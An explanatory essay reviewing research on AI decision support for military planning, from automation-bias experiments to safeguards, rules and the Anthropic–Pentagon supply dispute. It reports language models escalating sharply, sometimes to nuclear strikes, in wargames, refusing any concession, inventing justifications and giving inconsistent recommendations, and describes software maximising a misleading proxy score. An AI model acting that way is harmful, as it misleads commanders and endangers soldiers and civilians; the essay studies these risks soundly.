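*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested how much military personnel relied on a replica of a real targeting system. Its two experiments involved a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were at risk. More detailed information closed the gap. The researchers found no automation bias.

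The result is evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever the software recommends. But the study compared trust in two sources, so participants could have trusted both too much. It also doesn't show whether the extra detail helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones or just made the software more persuasive.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2024) tested software that labels objects on a screen. In simple simulated situations, the labels had no significant effect on whether participants chose to shoot. The participants relied on what they could see for themselves, which a planner deciding between two distant sectors can't do.

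Planning exercises are closer to allocation, but the evidence from them is thinner. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked a language model, GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this about 30 minutes into the game, but even then one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the players' later thinking stayed close to the plan, and that they nearly lost the game as a result. They call their evidence anecdotal.

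In another exercise that month, students proposed US responses to a Chinese cyberattack. They forgot to consider Taiwan, and the model's output did not mention it either. A missing suggestion is much harder for a staff to catch than a bad one. The aircraft experiments could not measure this kind of error because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that suggested which unit to send next in a small allocation problem. Participants protected a site with a drone, a patrol boat, a guard, an armed team and an emergency vehicle, with and without the assistant. They faced either five threats in ten minutes or 14 that could overlap. The suggestions were credible, but participants dealt with the threats no faster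 and no better. They made little use of the assistant, and it distracted them when they were busy. All ten participants were civilians. The models are now old and newer ones might do better, but the distraction could persist because reading advice takes attention however good the advice is.

Officers at the US Marine Corps staff college turned to a language model mostly when they were working outside their own field. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) describes an artillery officer who used it eagerly when planning supplies. In the largest exercise, many officers worked in their own specialities and saw less need for it. This is a sensible way to start an unfamiliar job, but it means people rely on the tool most where they are least able to notice its mistakes.

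Allocation may also attract less suspicion than targeting. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of senior officers at two US war colleges, who trusted AI more for non-lethal purposes. Moving a battalion on a map looks non-lethal, but it may decide which soldiers face an attack without help. The survey measured attitudes, so it is still a guess that officers would check allocation recommendations less carefully.

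### Language models in wargames

Most of the wargame tests put a language model in charge of a country, so they test judgement in a crisis more than decisions about where to place troops. In an early study, Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran five models through a simulated 14-day crisis in which the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to war. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), all five were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes with nuclear weapons, and Rivera and colleagues found no predictable pattern.

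More capable models can still escalate sharply in wargames. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three of them lead opposing nuclear powers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 looked restrained in open-ended games, where its median peak on the study's escalation scale was 175, but the median rose to 900 in games with a deadline. Anthropic's Claude reached around 850 in both versions, and Google's Gemini varied widely. None of the models made even a symbolic concession when it was losing.

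An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 only without a deadline would have called it cautious, but real headquarters usually have deadlines. The refusal to concede could also affect allocation, because an army with too few troops sometimes has to give up a town to save a front, just as the best plan for five battalions in the three-sector example left sector C empty. A model that avoids concessions might keep recommending reinforcements for a position that a commander should abandon. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and an exercise with one sector not worth holding would be an easy test.

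Machine recommendations can also be inconsistent. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same crisis with the same history and changed only the language of the prompt. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) reports that some recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. Models may recommend a launch just to win the game, since only one side has nuclear weapons and using them wins. But the right move is the same in both languages, so that incentive doesn't explain the difference.

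*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also cites work by Shrivastava and colleagues, who found that rewording a prompt, or simply running it again, can change a model's decision. If a staff runs the same prompt five times and the model recommends sending the reserve to sector A three times and to sector B twice, the officers know the model has no firm basis for choosing. Five identical answers are less informative, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

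People do sometimes moderate a machine's recommendations. In the War College exercise on the Chinese cyberattack, the students' final proposal was much less aggressive than the model's first recommendation.

### How an allocation recommendation goes wrong

Searching for the best unit makes false reports more dangerous. Suppose five battalions each have 70% of their soldiers, but one reports 90% and the other four report correctly. A program that picks the strongest battalion on record will choose the one with the false report every time, whereas a random choice would pick it one time in five. The same problem occurs if a battalion was at 90% before a week of heavy fighting and nobody has updated its record. Because the Pentagon's unit data is so scattered, outdated records may be common.

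Data about the enemy can mislead even without decoys. CSET warns that the availability of sensors can skew what a system detects. Suppose 100 enemy vehicles face each of two sectors, and drones find 80 in the first but only 40 in the second, where the weather is worse. Unless the system corrects for this, it will rate the first sector as twice as threatened. An enemy who wants the reserve sent to the first sector could produce the same effect by shooting down drones over the second.

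A score can also replace the aim it was supposed to measure. In Vietnam, where captured ground meant little, the US military counted enemy dead to measure progress. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, recounts that units exaggerated the count to please their superiors, and that it was a poor guide to the Viet Cong's determination. In a later study by General Douglas Kinnard, only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

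Software would maximise a score such as enemy losses more consistently than any human staff. Suppose a drone company could destroy 30 vehicles in sector A, which will hold anyway, or five in sector B, which will fall without help. A program that maximises enemy losses would send the company to A. The mistake would be hard to see in the results because enemy losses would rise as intended.

A single confident answer can hide that two plans are nearly equal. In the three-sector example, one plan placed the six battalions 3-2-1 and another placed them 3-3-0. If the forecast attack has a 45% chance and the other two attacks share the rest equally, 3-2-1 scores 8.08 points and 3-3-0 scores 8. If the chance is 40%, 3-2-1 scores 7.9 and 3-3-0 still scores 8. An intelligence officer could hardly defend one of those percentages over the other, yet which one is used determines whether anyone guards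 sector C. A commander who saw both scores would know to decide on other grounds, such as which plan is easier to change later.

Software can make a shortage of forces worse by finding more targets. Shereshevsky gives an illustration in which people identify 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system identifies 50 a day. The law of war permits attacks on these targets but does not require them. If commanders feel obliged to attack them all, they will need far more aircraft and ammunition.

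The slowest failure is that an army loses the people who can plan without the tool. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues discuss a related risk, "moral deskilling", in which people who leave ethical judgements to a machine lose practice in making them. The controlled experiments were too short to show whether planning skills decline similarly. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and each participant in the site-protection test finished within 90. An army could find out by having staffs plan without software a few times a year and comparing the results over time. It would also learn how long a headquarters needs to plan when jamming or a cyberattack cuts off the system.

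### What the person who decides can check

Nearly every army and company in this field promises that a human will make the final decision. After the second DASH experiment, Breaking Defense quoted Major General Robert Claude as saying that "for the foreseeable future" a human would have to make sure the plans were viable. Whether this protects anyone depends on what that person can find out before having to decide.

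Suppose software recommends moving a reserve battalion to sector B tonight, and the duty officer has 30 minutes. The times below are rough guesses.

| The recommendation assumes that | The officer could | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion has 500 fit soldiers | Phone its commander | 5 minutes |
| It can arrive by 4 a.m. | Compare the route with the latest road and bridge reports | 10 minutes |
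| Nobody else needs it more | Ask the neighbouring commanders | 15 minutes |
| No other move is clearly better | Draft an alternative and compare the two | An hour or more |
| The enemy will attack sector B | Question the intelligence staff about their evidence | Hours, and the answer may still be wrong |

The officer has time to check the first three, but must either trust the last two, which matter more, or delay the move. CSET similarly distinguishes predictions that follow from physical laws from predictions about people, for which good models and data are lacking. The fatal mistake at Gaza was about people, and an officer who had spent the night checking roads and headcounts would not have found it.

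Time pressure varies widely. Press reports said that Israeli officers approved some targets from Lavender, a system that identifies suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong. Brigade planning is much slower. Three staff officers from the 101st Airborne's 3rd Brigade write for the Modern War Institute that at Fort Polk their AI tool produced a first draft of an order in 30 minutes, but each complete order took about 23 hours. A staff on that schedule has time to check much of the draft, unless its commander shortens the schedule because the draft is ready sooner.

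A person who checks a machine's recommendations can also make decisions worse. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, 90 good and ten bad. An officer who accepts them all makes ten bad decisions. A second officer catches half of the bad recommendations but replaces one in ten of the good ones with something worse. That officer makes 14 bad decisions, five by accepting bad recommendations and nine by overruling good ones. If the second officer wrongly overrules only one good recommendation in 50, the total falls to about seven. Lushenko cites research in which teams of people and AI did worse than the better of the two working alone.

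Relying on an unaided staff also carries risk. Without software, the crews in DASH-3 produced valid plans less than half the time, and Israel's planners underestimated the size of the Hamas attack by a factor of more than 70. The useful comparison is between the decisions the same staff would actually carry out with the tool and without it.

Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that people may remain the official decision-makers without thinking critically enough about the system's output. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* makes a similar argument. The warning is reasonable, but the experiments suggest that uncritical reliance is not inevitable, because people resisted bad advice better when they could judge the matter themselves. The person in charge of an allocation decision therefore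 needs a source of information outside the system, such as a telephone line to the battalion, and the authority to reject the recommendation.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

CSET recommends that commanders set when, where and under what circumstances a unit may use a decision support system. It also wants armies to train and qualify operators, recertify units regularly, appoint a responsible AI officer in each unit, and record errors and harm. Other proposals include showing uncertainty, having people make their own plan first, and trying to break the software before using it. The evidence for these measures is uneven.

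Limits on using AI systems outside tested conditions have a strong rationale and some indirect support. These systems tend to fail when conditions differ from their training data, as the South Korean mine detector did when it moved from a test ground to natural terrain. The West Point experiment suggests that at least some users pay attention to such limits. Cadets changed 8.5% of their answers when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively and 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. The difference was negligible for the civilians. Nobody has shown that a commander under pressure would obey such a limit.

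The same result supports displaying uncertainty, provided the figures are accurate. In that experiment, cadets who trusted the "tested" adviser more were relying on a description unrelated to whether its advice was right. A program that shows 90% confidence has to be right about nine times out of ten, or the number will do harm. Armies can check this for arrival times by comparing predictions with what happened, but they can hardly check it for the chance that a town will hold, because each battle happens once.

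*Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced aversion to machine recommendations and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. But CSET points out that language models can invent justifications, which may lead people to accept a bad recommendation. A list of the reports behind a recommendation is safer than a well-written argument for it, because an officer can look up the reports.

Training looks promising, given how much better the cadets resisted wrong advice, but Horowitz and Kahn's results are a reason not to make it too short. In their survey, people with a moderate AI background relied on the machine more than those with very little. If individuals follow the same pattern as they learn, a one-day course could raise reliance before it improves judgement. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether they do.

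Wilcox and Metcalf recommend thinking a problem through before asking the AI. The only direct evidence for this is their anchored team, but the aircraft experiments may offer indirect support. Every participant in those experiments gave an answer before seeing any advice, so the low rates of automation bias come from people who already had this protection. An experiment in which half the participants saw the advice first would show how much answering first helps. A planning staff could spend 20 minutes drafting a rough deployment, then compare it with the AI's recommendation. Chapa and Cantu want teams to consult AI at fixed points in planning, which is compatible with this approach if the team does its own analysis first.

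There is good evidence that adversarial testing finds faults. In the Chinese air-attack simulations, a plan that did well against one opponent did much worse against another that could predict flight paths. Wilcox and Metcalf propose having officers break the models during training so that they see the limits first-hand. It is unknown whether officers who have done this catch more errors later.

There is almost no evidence yet that keeping records of overrides helps, though armed forces already keep similar records of accidents. On its own, an override rate of 2% could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is checking its recommendations. Armed forces could tell the difference by inserting a few deliberately flawed recommendations during exercises and counting how many the staff catch. They could also insert some unusual but sound ones and count how many the staff wrongly reject.

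### Rules for planning software

The best-known rules were written for weapons. The Pentagon's directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force when they employ autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A program that recommends where to put a battalion is not a weapon, so the directive's reviews and approvals don't cover it. The long-running UN talks also focus on weapons, and their draft text of May 2025 includes measures against automation bias only for autonomous weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues argue that this focus has drawn attention away from decision support systems, which may have more influence on how armies fight.

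Broader principles do apply to planning software, but they are much less specific. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles covered both combat and non-combat uses. NATO's 2021 principles require clear human responsibility and AI that is lawful, reliable, traceable and governable, among other things. Neither set specifies an acceptable error rate for reserve recommendations or a minimum time for an officer to review one.

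The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, explicitly covers decision support systems. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision on training, under which people who use or approve military AI should understand its limits well enough to make informed judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. The provision is the most relevant of the rules for a planning staff, but it is not legally binding and includes no test of whether a country has complied.

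Formal responsibility for the decision itself is clearer. The US Secretary of Defense still has to approve a transfer between commands, whatever software helped to prepare the order. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* warns that in practice responsibility can be spread so widely that nobody accepts it when the AI is wrong. Kahn and colleagues argue that senior leaders are at fault if they write army procedures that instruct officers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. A signed record of who approved the software for which tasks would make that fault easier to trace.

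### When the supplier and the army disagree

An army can also lose access to a tool that works. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for assurances that the US military would not use them for autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested a rehearing in October. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation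 Upheld* (2026).

The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. That argument is awkward for the Pentagon, because any company that updates a model can influence it. Anthropic's position is also awkward for armies, because a supplier that can refuse certain uses has some say over military operations, even if many people would agree with its limits. Planning software was not at the centre of the dispute, but a headquarters that relied on a barred model would still have to replace it.

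Software that can run on several companies' models, like the tool at the Marine Corps staff college, makes it easier to replace one model with another, but the models still behave differently. In Payne's games, a deadline transformed GPT-5.2's behaviour and barely affected Claude's, so a staff used to one model would have to learn how its replacement behaves. An army can prepare by storing its unit data in a form that other software can read, and by keeping its own set of old allocation problems for testing every new model. It should run the same tests after each update from its existing supplier, since an update can change the recommendations as much as switching suppliers can.
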